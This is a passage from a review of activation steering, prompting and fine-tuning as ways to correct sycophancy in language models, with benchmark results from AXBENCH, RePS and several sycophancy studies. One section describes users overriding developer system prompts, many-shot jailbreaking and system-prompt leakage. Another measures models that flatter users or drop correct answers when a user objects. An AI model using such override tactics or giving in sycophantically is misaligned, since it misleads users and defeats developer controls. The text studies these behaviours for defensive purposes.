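These curves fit the measurements closely, with R² above 0.95 in most cases (1 is a perfect fit). This is good evidence for the shape of the trade-off but weaker evidence for the explanation. The preference curve has up to nine adjustable numbers, and Xu and colleagues assume that the manifold exists without specifying its geometry. Their experiments also barely cover long conversations and safety-critical content.

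They use the analysis to design a training objective called SPLIT:

loss = λ₊L₊ + λ₋L₋ + γ · max(0, θ − (L₋ − L₊))

L₊ and L₋ are the negative log-probabilities of the two answers, and λ₊, λ₋ and γ weight the terms. The first two terms keep both answers likely, which protects utility. The last penalises the model until its preference reaches the margin θ. AXBENCH gives a combined score out of 2 for concept, instruction-following and fluency. With SPLIT, Gemma scored 1.65 using a steering vector, 1.64 using LoRA and 1.62 using a direct weight change. A mean-difference vector scored 1.06. In this test, at least, the method used to find the change mattered more than whether it was applied to the bias or to the weights. An older objective slightly beat SPLIT on Gemma for both LoRA and direct weight changes.

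### Is steering a form of adaptation?

If steering and fine-tuning are so similar mathematically, it seems reasonable to judge them by the same standards, as Ostermann and colleagues do with eight criteria. A good rating on a criterion means that papers commonly demonstrate the property, while a mixed rating can mean conflicting results, too little research or strong dependence on the task.

| Criterion | Meaning | Prompting | Mean-difference steering |
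|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The change holds across repeated trials and similar inputs | Mixed | Good |
| Generalisation | It carries over to new settings | Mixed | Mixed |
| Specificity | It leaves other behaviour alone | Mixed | Good |
| Compute efficiency | It takes little computation to build and run | Good | Good |
| Data efficiency | It needs few examples | Good | Good |
| Composability | It combines with other changes | Good | Mixed |
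| Usability | People can apply and evaluate it easily | Good | Mixed |
| Reversibility | People can remove or adjust it without lasting effects | Good | Good |

They describe full fine-tuning as reliable on its target task, but say it requires a lot of computation and data and is prone to damaging other abilities. They rate steering with SAE features worse than mean-difference steering on computation and data because it requires training the SAE first.

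Ostermann and colleagues define adaptation as "any systematic method that reliably modifies model behavior to meet new requirements". Steering's equivalence to a bias change supports their case for including it. If changing a bias by training counts as adaptation, it would be odd to exclude the same change when it is computed by subtracting two averages. But the definition requires reliability, so whether steering qualifies depends on experiments. Their evidence for composability is also indirect, since they cite work by Ilharco and others on task vectors, which are differences between weights, not activations.

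They recommend weight changes when the new behaviour should be global and persistent, prompting for quick and exploratory changes, and steering when the change is contextual, conditional or temporary. A developer probably wants to reduce sycophancy permanently and in every conversation, which by this advice calls for fine-tuning. Steering would then be a stopgap, like OpenAI's prompt edit. But a developer can make a fixed vector permanent by putting it in a bias term, so persistence alone is a weak reason to prefer fine-tuning. The stronger reason is that fine-tuning can make the correction depend on context.

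### GPT-6 Astra's edit of Qwen

An experiment from November 2026 shows that a weight change can depend on context without any fine-tuning. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, to improve the small open model Qwen3.5-0.8B at mathematics without using gradients. Qwen often repeats the same lines of reasoning until it runs out of space. Astra changed 0.016% of Qwen's weights, and Qwen's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The researchers called this "native" weight editing and predicted that language models would soon optimise weights by reasoning about them.

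Honnibal (2026) objected in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* that the headline conflated two techniques. Astra had identified some very small networks by reading their raw weights, but it improved Qwen by writing Python programs.

In *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, Barry (2026) used the logs to work out what the edit does. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive piece of reasoning and a looping version of it. It then took 15 minutes to build a unit-length mean-difference vector u from these pairs.

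Astra then edited the last matrix of the MLP in two layers. The output of this matrix is a weighted sum of its 3,584 columns, and the MLP's current activations h set the weight of each column. Astra changed a column wⱼ to

wⱼ − α(u · wⱼ)u

With α = 1, the column no longer pushes towards looping. With α = 6, which Astra chose, a column that used to add a along u now adds −5a. Astra edited only the 64 columns in each layer that pushed hardest towards looping on looping text. All the changes lie along u, so the whole edit to a layer is

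ΔW = uvᵀ

where v holds one number per column. At each token, the edited layer adds an extra (v · h)u to the residual stream. On training problems, removing the u component from every column in the two layers raised accuracy from about 9% to 33%, while the control edit with a random direction reached only 12.5%.

Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, conclude that the edit is a special case of context-dependent activation steering. The direction u is fixed, and the strength v · h varies linearly with the current activations. In the notation of Xu and colleagues, the same edit is a rank-1 LoRA that Astra built without training. Both descriptions are correct, but the steering description is more informative about how Astra found the edit. It also led Wang and colleagues to keep u and train a "sensing vector" to set the strength, which worked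 better than Astra's version.

They also found that Astra's short synthetic texts gave a substantially better direction than Qwen's own reasoning did. Barry saw a smaller gap. With v chosen by a separate optimisation, Astra's direction scored 51.7% on MATH-500 and a direction from Qwen's own output scored 47.8%.

The gain looks less impressive when compared with leaving Qwen's long "thinking" mode off, which is the default. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports that the unedited model scored 44–52% with this setting in an independent re-run. In Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, Astra's edits raised the mathematics score only from 6.8% to 7.7% at best. The edit seems to have removed an obstacle without adding much ability. For sycophancy, v would be the harder part, since a mistaken user is much harder to recognise than a loop.

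### When directions stop behaving linearly

The linear representation hypothesis holds that a model represents high-level concepts as directions in activation space. Computing mean-difference vectors and adjusting a steering coefficient both draw on this hypothesis. In a 2024 note, Chris Olah of Anthropic divided it into two claims. The first, "composition as addition", is that concepts combine by adding their vectors, so a model represents feedback in an informal style as the vector for feedback plus the vector for informality. The second, "intensity as scaling", is that a longer vector in the same direction means more of the concept, or more confidence that it is present.

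Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, used ordinary language models to build a counterexample to each claim. In the first experiment, a single direction v steered a model for four different tasks at four different strengths. If scaling the vector controlled intensity, a larger coefficient would give more of the same behaviour. Instead, the model did a different task at each coefficient, such as writing responses with negative sentiment, and did not do the other three. In the second experiment, v₁ steered for one task and v₂ for another, while v₁ + v₂ steered for an unrelated third task.

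Hewitt used gradient descent to search for vectors with exactly this behaviour. One could object that these vectors are artificial, and that a mean-difference vector would behave better because it comes from the model's own activations. Hewitt replies that averages in such a high-dimensional space are odd objects too, and asks anyone who relies on the distinction to define "natural" precisely. That is a fair request, but the experiments don't show how often vectors behave this way without being designed to. Hewitt also accepts that some directions may be truly linear. Ostermann and colleagues' argument requires only that approximate linearity is common and stable enough to be useful, and two constructed counterexamples do not refute that.

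The smooth curves that Xu and colleagues found don't settle the question either, because the researchers tracked one concept at a time. If a vector began to produce another behaviour at a higher strength, their utility score might fall, but the score wouldn't identify the new behaviour.

Hewitt's results give a developer who has tested a sycophancy correction only at α = 2 no reason to discard the test. If the steered model did well on a broad set of questions at that strength, that finding holds whether or not the hypothesis is true. The results do undermine guesses about other strengths. Suppose users complain that the corrected model has become too blunt, and the developer halves α. The test at α = 2 doesn't establish that this will halve the correction and reduce side effects, though for many vectors that may be roughly what happens. Similarly, if the developer adds a second vector, such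 as one that reduces flattery, testing each vector alone doesn't establish how the model will behave with both.

Corrections whose strength varies by design need wider testing. Activation capping and edits like Astra's vary in strength from token to token, so tests have to include conversations that produce both weak and strong corrections.

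## Head-to-head comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning

### AXBENCH

Steering, LoRA and fine-tuning are similar enough mathematically that only experiments can show which works best, and few experiments have compared all three with prompting on the same task. The main one is AXBENCH, which Wu and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. They used two small open models from Google, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and steered each at two layers. Each of the four combinations of model and layer has its own list of 500 concepts, taken from the labels of SAE features at that layer. The model has to follow an ordinary instruction while working a concept, such as terms related to apple trees, into its reply.

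For each concept, the trained methods learned from 144 examples, half of which contained the concept. Prompting used none of these examples; instead, GPT-4o-mini wrote a prompt telling the model to include the concept.

A judge model then gave every reply three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently. The score is the harmonic mean of the three:

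score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Suppose a fluent reply mentions apple trees naturally but answers only part of the user's question. Its ratings are 2, 1 and 2, so its score is 3/(0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. If the reply ignored the question, its instruction rating and its score would both be 0, although the ordinary average of its ratings would still be 1.33. A mediocre reply with three ratings of 1 would score 1.

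| Method | What it changes | Average of the four tests | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The text | 0.894 | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoReFT | Activations at four layers, by a trained formula | 0.741 | 0.722 | 0.777 |
| Full fine-tuning | All the weights | 0.676 (2B only) | 0.714 | Not run |
| LoRA | A small add-on to the weights | 0.615 | 0.641 | 0.602 |
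| ReFT-r1 | Activations at one layer, by a trained vector | 0.543 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Mean difference | Activations at one layer | 0.239 | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| SAE feature | Activations at one layer | 0.165 | 0.151 | 0.191 |

The lowest possible score above 0 is 1, so an average of 0.239 means that at least three-quarters of the replies steered with a mean-difference vector scored 0 on at least one criterion. For replies steered with SAE features, the share was at least 83%.

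Most of prompting's lead comes from the larger model. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, prompting, LoReFT and full fine-tuning score almost the same. On Gemma-2-9B, prompting's score rises by 0.344, more than twice as much as any other method's, probably because the larger model follows instructions better. Comparing full fine-tuning's average with prompting's 0.894 is also misleading, because Wu and colleagues ran full fine-tuning only on the smaller model and for just 20 concepts.

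LoReFT (low-rank representation fine-tuning) is a steering method despite its name. It leaves the weights alone and replaces a few components of each prompt token's activation with values that a trained formula computes from that activation. A trained form of steering therefore came second on AXBENCH, ahead of LoRA, while the untrained mean difference came nearly last. This doesn't show that steering generally beats fine-tuning, because AXBENCH gives each method little data and a company repairing a popular model could collect far more.

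Wu and colleagues also found that stronger steering steadily lowered the instruction ratings, which fits the trade-off between preference and utility that Xu and colleagues measured. Xu and colleagues got 1.06 from a mean-difference vector on ten of the concepts, so the method's low average depends heavily on the choice of concepts and settings.

### A rebuttal on sparse autoencoders

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebutted the poor result for SAEs. They suspected that the features were better than their machine-written labels. If a label described its feature badly, steering with that feature would fail to produce the concept the label named.

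They replaced these labels with tags that people had put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball" on a question about baseball. For each feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which the feature was active and predicted the tag whenever that share passed a threshold. They kept up to 50 of the best matches between features and tags. To steer, they fixed the feature's value at one of 20 strengths between 100 and 575, chosen separately for each feature using replies to 20 instructions.

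With tags from several of the forums, SAE steering in Gemma-2-9B came close to LoRA's AXBENCH score. Prompting still did better, and its scores rose too, perhaps because "baseball" is easier for a model to write about than a long machine-written description. On the concept rating alone, steering scored nearly as high as prompting, so most of the remaining gap must come from fluency and following the instruction. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves call feature steering "controlled damage" and think it is less useful in production than in research.

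The match with LoRA is weaker evidence than it looks. LoRA's score comes from AXBENCH's original concepts, and nobody retrained LoRA on the simpler tags, which improved prompting's results and might have improved LoRA's too. The selection also favours the SAE, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the tags for which a good feature existed. A developer who has to reduce sycophancy can't switch to a behaviour that the SAE represents well.

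In June 2026 one of AXBENCH's creators replied with a comic song, *Methodological disaster zone*. Its annotations point out that SAEs were promoted as a way to find features without labelled data, yet supervision keeps being reintroduced. The Stack Exchange tags are an example of this, and a developer who already has labelled examples could compute or train a vector from them directly.

The scoring is also somewhat uncertain. Jørgensen and Hansen found that the judge model gave a concept rating of 0 to some replies that matched or nearly matched the requested topic. In a small trial, Danish bachelor students tended to rate some aspects of the replies more generously than the judge did. The trial showed no clear bias towards any steering method, so the ranking may be more reliable than the individual scores.

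### Inserting a concept and suppressing one

A more serious limit for judging corrections is that AXBENCH tests whether a method can make a model insert a concept into its answers. A model that behaves normally scores 0, because it answers the question without mentioning apple trees. A developer correcting a fault wants the model to behave normally, with only the faulty behaviour removed. This may need a weaker intervention than insertion, because it only has to make one kind of likely text less likely, whereas insertion has to make unlikely text likely, often where it doesn't belong. A method with a low AXBENCH score could therefore still correct a fault well.

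Later work has mostly studied insertion. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), a paper on training steering vectors, explicitly excludes suppression and notes that its method would need separately trained strengths for it. The main exception is *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025), by Wu, Yu and colleagues, who include several of AXBENCH's creators. Their method, reference-free preference steering (RePS), trains one vector w for both insertion and suppression.

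Each training example has an ordinary response y and a response y_c that contains the concept. When the vector is present, the model should prefer y_c. When the activation has no component along w, the model should prefer y. To remove the component, RePS uses

h′ = h − [max(0, h·w) / ‖w‖²] · w

which is the same as activation capping with an upper limit of 0. If L(y) is the average log-probability per token of a response, training minimises

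−log σ(β₊L(y_c) − L(y)) − log σ(β₋L(y) − L(y_c))

where σ is the sigmoid. The first term uses the model with the vector added, and the second uses the model with the component removed. The weight β₊ is the amount by which the unsteered model's log-probability for y exceeds that for y_c, or 1 if that is larger. If these log-probabilities are −20 and −50, β₊ is 30, so training works hardest on responses that the model would otherwise hardly ever write.

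BiPO, an older method, also trains on preferences but discourages large departures from the original model. Wu, Yu and colleagues dropped this restraint because inserted concepts are often strange in context, like the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming. On the Gemma 2 models, BiPO vectors scored only about 0.2 for insertion. The restraint may be less of a handicap for sycophancy, since an honest answer to a mistaken user is not strange, and a correction should also keep the model close to the original.

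The researchers tested suppression on user requests rewritten to draw out the concept. They either used a system prompt to tell the model to avoid the concept or applied the vector with a negative coefficient. They scored the replies as in AXBENCH, except that they reversed the concept rating, so a reply without the concept got 2. The table gives their results for prompts and RePS vectors, with the vector for Gemma-2-9B applied at layer 20. The last two columns come from a separate test of different behaviours, in which the user tries to override the correction.

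| Model | Insertion: prompt | Insertion: vector | Suppression: prompt | Suppression: vector | Override attempt: prompt | Override attempt: vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.075 | 0.892 | 1.447 | 1.100 | 0.561 | 0.952 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.486 | 1.230 | 1.297 | 1.035 | 0.427 | 0.870 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.547 | 1.269 | 1.258 | 1.031 | 0.275 | 0.734 |

Without an attempt to override the suppression, prompting suppressed concepts better than vectors in every comparison, including those on Gemma-2-2B. The training method made less difference than it had for insertion. Vectors trained to reproduce example responses did slightly better than RePS vectors on the Gemma 2 models and worse on the two Gemma 3 models. The layer mattered more than the training method. In Gemma-2-9B, moving the RePS vector from layer 20 to layer 31 reduced its suppression score from 1.100 to 0.834.

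These results are evidence against using a steering vector where a prompt would work, but they concern only which topics a model discusses. An instruction not to mention apple trees is easy for a model to follow because compliance depends only on the words in its output. Following an instruction not to be sycophantic requires recognising when agreement is unwarranted, so prompting may have less of an advantage there.

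For suppression, Wu, Yu and colleagues compared only vectors and prompts, so their experiments can't show whether LoRA removes a behaviour better than steering does. For insertion, they also trained LoRA and LoReFT with RePS, and on Gemma-3-27B both scored lower than the single vector (0.982 and 0.436, against 1.269). They suspect that more tuning would have helped.

### When the user tries to override the correction

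A system prompt and a user's message both reach the model as text, and a user can tell the model to ignore the system prompt. Wu, Yu and colleagues tested this with 20 behaviours that code can check, such as including a telephone number. The developer wants the model to avoid the behaviour, and the user explicitly asks it to disregard the developer's instruction.

The vectors held up much better than the prompts. The prompt's score also fell as the models grew, from 0.561 on Gemma-2-9B to 0.275 on Gemma-3-27B. Wu, Yu and colleagues explain that models that are better at following instructions are also better at following an instruction to ignore earlier ones. Repeating the system prompt after the user's message lowered the score on the largest model further, to 0.135. A user can't cancel a vector by telling the model to ignore it, though the user's text still affects the activations to which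 the vector is added.

The paper concludes that the vectors were more robust on all the models, but this depends on the layer. In Gemma-2-9B, the RePS vector at layer 31 scored 0.518, slightly below the prompt's score, so a developer who chose that layer would have lost the main advantage of steering.

The vectors' advantage was also smaller against many-shot jailbreaking, in which the user fills the message with examples of the model breaking its instructions. On Gemma-3-12B, the vector did much better than a system prompt in the usual place, before the user's message, especially as the number of examples grew. It only matched a system prompt placed after the message, but with that placement the model tends to reveal the system prompt to the user.

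Sycophancy often appears when a user insists, because each objection adds text that competes with the system prompt's instructions on honesty. The override results suggest that a steering vector could resist this pressure better than a prompt, but repeated objections differ from a command to ignore instructions, so this needs its own test. Resistance can also be unwanted. If someone asks for encouragement before an exam, the model should probably give it, and a developer can write that exception into a prompt far more easily than into a fixed vector.

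### Copying what a prompt does

If prompting usually works better than steering, one way to improve steering is to find out what a prompt does to the activations and copy it. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) take a response that a model wrote under a steering prompt and run it through the model twice, once with the prompt and once without. The response is the same both times, so the difference in activations at each token is the effect of the prompt.

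This effect is very uneven. In Llama-3.2-3B, a prompt that asked for sycophancy changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. A fixed vector can even make the activations in the layer where it is added less like those of a prompted model than they would be without steering, though later layers undo part of the mismatch.

Their replacement keeps a single direction z but lets the activation set the strength:

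h′ = h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · z

If w·h + b is 2.0 at one token, 0.3 at the next and −1.2 at a third, then with α = 1 the method adds 2z at the first, 0.3z at the second and nothing at the third. This is close to the form of Astra's edit to Qwen. Training adjusts w, b and z until the steered activations resemble those the prompt produces. The method can be used in one layer or in all of them. The training data includes only responses in which the prompt worked, so steering can in principle do better than the prompt.

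Steering every layer beat prompting on two of AXBENCH's four tests, scoring 0.871 on Gemma-2-2B and 1.120 on Gemma-2-9B, against 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting. The gain came from higher concept ratings, but on the smaller model the replies became noticeably less relevant to the question.

Most of the improvement over ordinary steering came from imitating the prompt and steering in every layer, and less came from varying the steering by token. In Heyman and Vandeputte's tests on Gemma-2-9B, a fixed vector trained to imitate the prompt scored 0.903 when applied in one layer, and a version that varied by token scored 0.900 in the same layer. When applied in every layer, fixed vectors scored 1.053 and vectors that varied by token scored 1.120.

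Heyman and Vandeputte compared prompting and steering as ways to produce three character traits, one of them sycophancy. They adjusted the steering strength until the steered replies were as coherent as the prompted ones, then compared how strongly the replies showed the trait, averaged over the three. On Qwen2.5-7B, prompting scored 71.6 out of 100. Steering scored 34.8 with a mean-difference vector in one layer, 83.6 with fixed vectors in all layers and 83.9 with the token-by-token version. On the two Llama models, prompting scored above 90 and the best steering method scored only a few points higher.

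Prompting kept a clearer lead on detailed instructions. On Gemma-2-9B, prompting got 85.7% of cases right in IFEval, a test of whether models follow formatting requests, and the best steering method got 71.9%. Prompting also came first on Phi-3-mini, while the best steering method was slightly ahead on Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. Steering lost accuracy partly because some requests specify a number, such as two sections or three, which a single direction cannot represent. When Heyman and Vandeputte left out those requests, their all-layer method did better than prompting on three of the four models.

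The method learns from a prompt that already works, so a developer would need a reason not to just use the prompt. One good reason would be that steering is harder to override, but Heyman and Vandeputte did not test for this. Another is that a prompt may work only some of the time, and training on its successes could make the model's behavior more consistent. To correct sycophancy, the developer would first need a prompt that makes the model candid without making it contrary, and the steering trained on it would inherit any mistakes in that prompt.

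### Using a prompt and a vector together

A developer can also combine prompting with steering. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) compared prompts, mean-difference vectors and both together on a more ordinary task, writing summaries. They used 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters and built each vector from 100 contrasting pairs of texts. They tried to change the summaries' topic focus, sentiment, readability and toxicity.

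On small models, the vectors generally gave stronger control than prompts. Llama 1B's summaries averaged a sentiment score of −0.08 with a neutral prompt and 0.27 with one that encouraged optimism. A vector alone gave 0.20 at strength 1 and 0.79 at strength 2. A prompt that discouraged a topic reduced its score only from 0.14 to 0.13, while a vector reduced it to 0.10 at strength −1 and 0.02 at strength −2. On larger models, prompts and vectors were about equally strong.

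Mean-difference vectors look far better here than in AXBENCH, probably for two reasons. First, sentiment and readability affect a whole text, while many AXBENCH concepts are narrow. Sycophancy seems more like sentiment than like a narrow concept such as apple trees, which is mildly encouraging for steering. Second, the prompts here only added a short directive to a standard request, whereas AXBENCH had a language model write a prompt for each concept. Part of the vectors' advantage may therefore come from weak prompts.

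Prompts had almost no effect on the quality of the summaries, but vectors with a strength above 2 in either direction damaged it badly. Before the text became repetitive, it began to include invented facts that matched the steering target. For example, a vector for positive sentiment sometimes added happy events that weren't in the article. Braun and colleagues also tried not applying the vector at tokens where the activation was already further towards the target than the average positive example. This protected quality but weakened control.

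Combining a prompt with a steering vector gave the strongest control. On Gemma 12B, a vector at strength 0.5 with a matching prompt changed average sentiment by about 0.5, while the vector alone needed a strength of about 1.5 to do the same. The combination helps because the vector can be used at a lower strength, which harms the text less. At any given strength, though, the combination can harm quality more than the vector alone, and in topic steering on one of the Qwen models, the damage became clear above a strength of 1.

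Heyman and Vandeputte found a similar benefit on IFEval. Combining their single-layer steering method with the prompt raised accuracy over the prompt alone on all four models, from 61.8% to 85.5% on Mistral-7B and from 85.7% to 93.1% on Gemma-2-9B. Coherence fell by six points out of 100 on Mistral-7B and barely changed on Gemma-2-9B. On Phi-3-mini, one fixed vector had almost no effect on its own, with accuracy at 11.6%, but it raised accuracy from 72.5% to 78.9% when combined with the prompt. The vector may have increased the model's attention to the instruction.

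A developer who has put in a stopgap prompt, as OpenAI did overnight, could therefore leave it in place and add a steering vector at modest strength. The developer has to choose the coefficient with the prompt in place, because a strength that suits the vector alone may be too much when combined with the prompt. Neither experiment compared the combination with a fine-tuned model, so it is unclear how much it would reduce the need for fine-tuning.

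## Experiments on sycophancy

Experiments on sycophancy test whether a fault the model already has can be removed, whereas most of the comparisons so far involved adding something to a model's replies, such as a topic or a character trait. The sycophancy experiments use open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and measure several things: whether a model abandons a correct answer, repeats an expert's mistake, sides with a user's opinion, or prefers a flattering reply to a candid one.

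### How far steering reduces it

Steering most clearly reduces a model's tendency to give way when a user expresses mild doubt. Genadi and colleagues asked a model questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and had the user question each answer. They measured the share of initially correct answers that the model then abandoned. They compared steering in selected attention heads with steering elsewhere in the model, steering with random vectors, and a system prompt that told the model not to agree blindly with incorrect statements.

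| Correction | Gemma-3 4B: correct answers abandoned | Gemma-3 4B: accuracy after the objection | Llama-3.2 3B: correct answers abandoned | Llama-3.2 3B: accuracy after the objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 42.6% | 51.7% | 37.2% |
| System prompt | 40.7% | 48.1% | 37.5% | 48.2% |
| Random vectors in the heads | 45.1% | 42.7% | 42.7% | 39.0% |
| Steering the MLP | 43.9% | 39.6% | 44.4% | 39.8% |
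| Steering the residual stream | 41.2% | 46.9% | 44.2% | 39.0% |
| Steering the heads | 34.4% | 53.6% | 25.0% | 49.3% |

On Llama, steering the heads halved the share of abandoned answers, although random vectors in the same heads also reduced it, by 9 points. The improvement on Gemma was small. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 164 questions, in which case the number of abandoned answers would have fallen from 44 to 21 on Llama and from 35 to 31 on Gemma.

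The same settings also helped on two other tests, though less. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects, the share of abandoned answers fell from 52.0% to 44.4% on Gemma and from 63.9% to 58.8% on Llama. On ARC, a test of science questions, it fell by about 1 point on Gemma and 7 on Llama.

Steering often left the deferential tone in place. When questioned about whether *T. rex* lived closer in time to *Stegosaurus* or to humans, the unsteered model apologised and switched to the wrong answer. The steered model replied "You are absolutely correct to question me! My apologies" and then repeated the right answer. This counts as a success on the test, but a user bothered by flattery would hardly notice an improvement.

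Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*, report much larger reductions. They took 285 four-option MMLU questions and added a fictional expert who endorsed a wrong answer. They made one version of each question for each of its three wrong options, giving 855 prompts. They tested five models with 8 billion parameters on six prompt layouts, some with one expert and some with two.

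To build the vector, they first estimated how much each token had contributed to a sycophantic answer. They then replaced the five most influential tokens with blank padding, ran the prompt again, and averaged the difference:

v = mean(h_original − h_blanked)

The contrast is between a prompt with and without the words that mattered most, so nobody has to write a second set of examples.

The models sided with the expert less often in all 30 combinations of model and layout. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the rate fell from 76.5% to 24.3% in one layout. The largest drop was from 96.1% to 25.1%, on Llama-3.0-8B-Instruct with two experts, and the smallest was about 7 percentage points.

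Many of the best results ended up close to 25%, which is also how often a model would match the expert if it guessed blindly among the four options or always answered with the same letter. A model that ignored the expert, got 60% of the questions right and spread its errors evenly would match the expert only about 13% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues take the results near 25% to mean that steering brings different models into a similar state with little deference, but a drop to 24.3% could also mean that the model stopped being able to answer. Accuracy after steering would help to settle this, but they don't report it, and they didn't test random vectors.

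The method also raises doubts. The published formula adds v with a positive coefficient, although v represents the influence of the words that produced the sycophantic answers, so one would expect it to be subtracted. Nguyen and colleagues also chose the layer and strength that gave the lowest sycophancy rate, using some of the same questions they later report results on. If a setting broke the model and brought the rate down to 25%, this search could have selected it. The search also found rates below 25%, which supports their reading. One of these was 13.3% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but that was the best of 20 settings on only 72 prompts.

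For opinions, the size of the effect depends heavily on the measure. Kelkar and colleagues used questions from a survey of philosophers. The user states a view, and the model chooses between two positions, one of which matches the user's. The table shows how much each vector changed the share of sycophantic answers and the sycophancy score, which is the difference in log-probability between the two answers.

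| Vector | Gemma 2 27B: score (starts at 1.01) | Gemma 2 27B: rate (starts at 59.7%) | Qwen 3 32B: score (starts at 3.00) | Qwen 3 32B: rate (starts at 84%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | −0.88 | −8.9 points | −1.97 | −20.9 points |
| Skeptic | −0.71 | −9.6 | −1.82 | −18.1 |
| Devil's Advocate | −0.52 | −8.7 | −2.27 | −16.6 |
| Judge | −0.56 | −9.3 | −1.70 | −4.4 |
| Random, at the roles' coefficient | −0.15 | +3.0 | −0.76 | −1.6 |
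| Random, at CAA's coefficient | −0.22 | −0.5 | −1.10 | −5.3 |

On average, the three role vectors achieved 68% of CAA's reduction in the score on Gemma and 98% on Qwen. This is impressive for vectors not built to reduce sycophancy, but the percentages only measure their effect relative to CAA's. On Gemma, both CAA and the role vectors lowered the sycophancy rate by just 9 to 10 points from 59.7%.

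Gemma also had little sycophancy to remove. It strongly favours whichever option comes first, so Kelkar and colleagues asked every question in both orders. A model that always chose the first option would then match the user exactly half the time, and Gemma matched the user about 50% of the time after steering. A model too damaged to read the question could also score 50%, but damage is a less likely explanation here because random vectors of the same strength lowered Gemma's rate little, if at all.

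Random vectors complicate the results more on Qwen than on Gemma. At CAA's coefficient, they lowered Qwen's score by 1.10 on average, more than half of CAA's reduction, and their effects varied widely. The role vectors' effects were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond the random average, compared with 2.5 to 3.8 on Gemma. Part of the improvement on Qwen may therefore come from disturbing the model, whatever the vector's direction. The Judge vector lowered Qwen's score nearly as much as CAA did but changed far fewer answers. It seems to have made Qwen less confident in its sycophantic choices without reversing most of them.

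A role's name is a poor predictor of how its vector affects sycophancy. Steering towards Peacekeeper, Pacifist or Collaborator didn't reliably increase sycophancy. Scientist and Contrarian reduced it on both models, but on Qwen only when steering away from the role. In Gemma, the Judge vector is closer to Peacekeeper than to Skeptic or Devil's Advocate. Before reusing a role vector, a developer would have to test it on the model in question, including whether to steer towards or away from the role.

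The test closest to the complaints about GPT-4o shows a small gain. For *Beacon*, Pandey, Puniya and colleagues (2026) collected 420 prompts, many of them about personal and ethical problems, each with a flattering reply and a candid one. In one prompt, a manager asks whether to give a positive review to a colleague whose work was poor while she was going through a divorce. The model has to say which reply is better, and its answer is compared with the judgment of trained annotators.

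Pandey and colleagues built a mean-difference vector for Qwen 2.5 7B from 45 prompts and tested it on 45 others. They reported that accuracy rose from 66.67% to 75.76%. Their breakdown of the mistakes implies that the number fell from 15 to 11, which would put the final accuracy at 75.56%, so the published figure may contain a small error. A difference of four mistakes could easily be due to chance.

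The mix of mistakes also changed. "Hedged sycophancy", in which a reply uses cautious wording to avoid open disagreement, rose from four of 15 failures (26.67%) to seven of 11 (63.64%). Mistakes that put reassurance ahead of analysis fell from seven to two. Steering may have replaced open sycophancy with a subtler kind, but the numbers are too small to be sure, and in Beacon the model under test classifies its own mistakes. Beacon also tests only whether the model recognises a candid reply, not whether it writes one.

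### Whether justified agreement survives

All of these scores improve if the model simply disagrees more, whether or not the user is right. Buchan sets out three hypotheses about what a steering vector built from agreeing and disagreeing replies might do:

- It reduces deference to the user, so agreement with true statements stays the same.
- It pushes the model from yes to no, so every kind of agreement falls equally.
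- It pushes against agreement in general, but some kinds of agreement resist the push better than others.

The 50 test statements cover four kinds of topic. Six topics are matters of taste, such as cats and dogs. Seven are matters of opinion on which training may have given the model a preference, such as remote work. Six are common misconceptions, and six are settled facts. Buchan called a topic sycophantic if the unsteered model agreed with both sides more than 60% of the time. Seven topics met this standard.

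On those seven, Llama-3-8B-Instruct agreed with 93.2% of the statements before steering. It agreed with correct statements of settled fact 95.7% of the time, so both kinds of agreement could fall by about the same amount. With α = 2, steering reduced sycophantic agreement by 88.9% and correct agreement by 14.3%. (Elsewhere Buchan gives 20% for correct agreement, apparently on a slightly different set.) The loss of correct agreement rules out the first hypothesis, and the unequal drops rule out the second. With a random vector, the two reductions differed by only 7.3 points, compared with 74.6 for the real one.

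Researchers usually test sycophancy with claims that the model ought to reject, but such a test would have missed the damage that steering did here. The unsteered model agreed with false claims such as "The Earth is flat" less than 6% of the time, so steering could hardly lower the figure. A developer who tested only claims the model ought to reject would see a large drop in agreement on matters of taste and no change on facts, and would conclude that the correction was precise. The steered model's loss of agreement on facts appears only when the user makes a true claim, such as "The Earth is round."

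Testing only one side of a question can also make a preference look like sycophancy. The model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies but usually rejected the opposite statement.

The damage also depends on how the user asks. Buchan's main prompt told the model to act as a friend in a casual conversation. With this wording and α = 1, steering reduced correct agreement by only 3%. With a neutral question, correct agreement fell from 100% to 70%, even though the model was hardly sycophantic before steering. Many users ask plain factual questions, so a correction that runs in every conversation would give them the side effect without any benefit.

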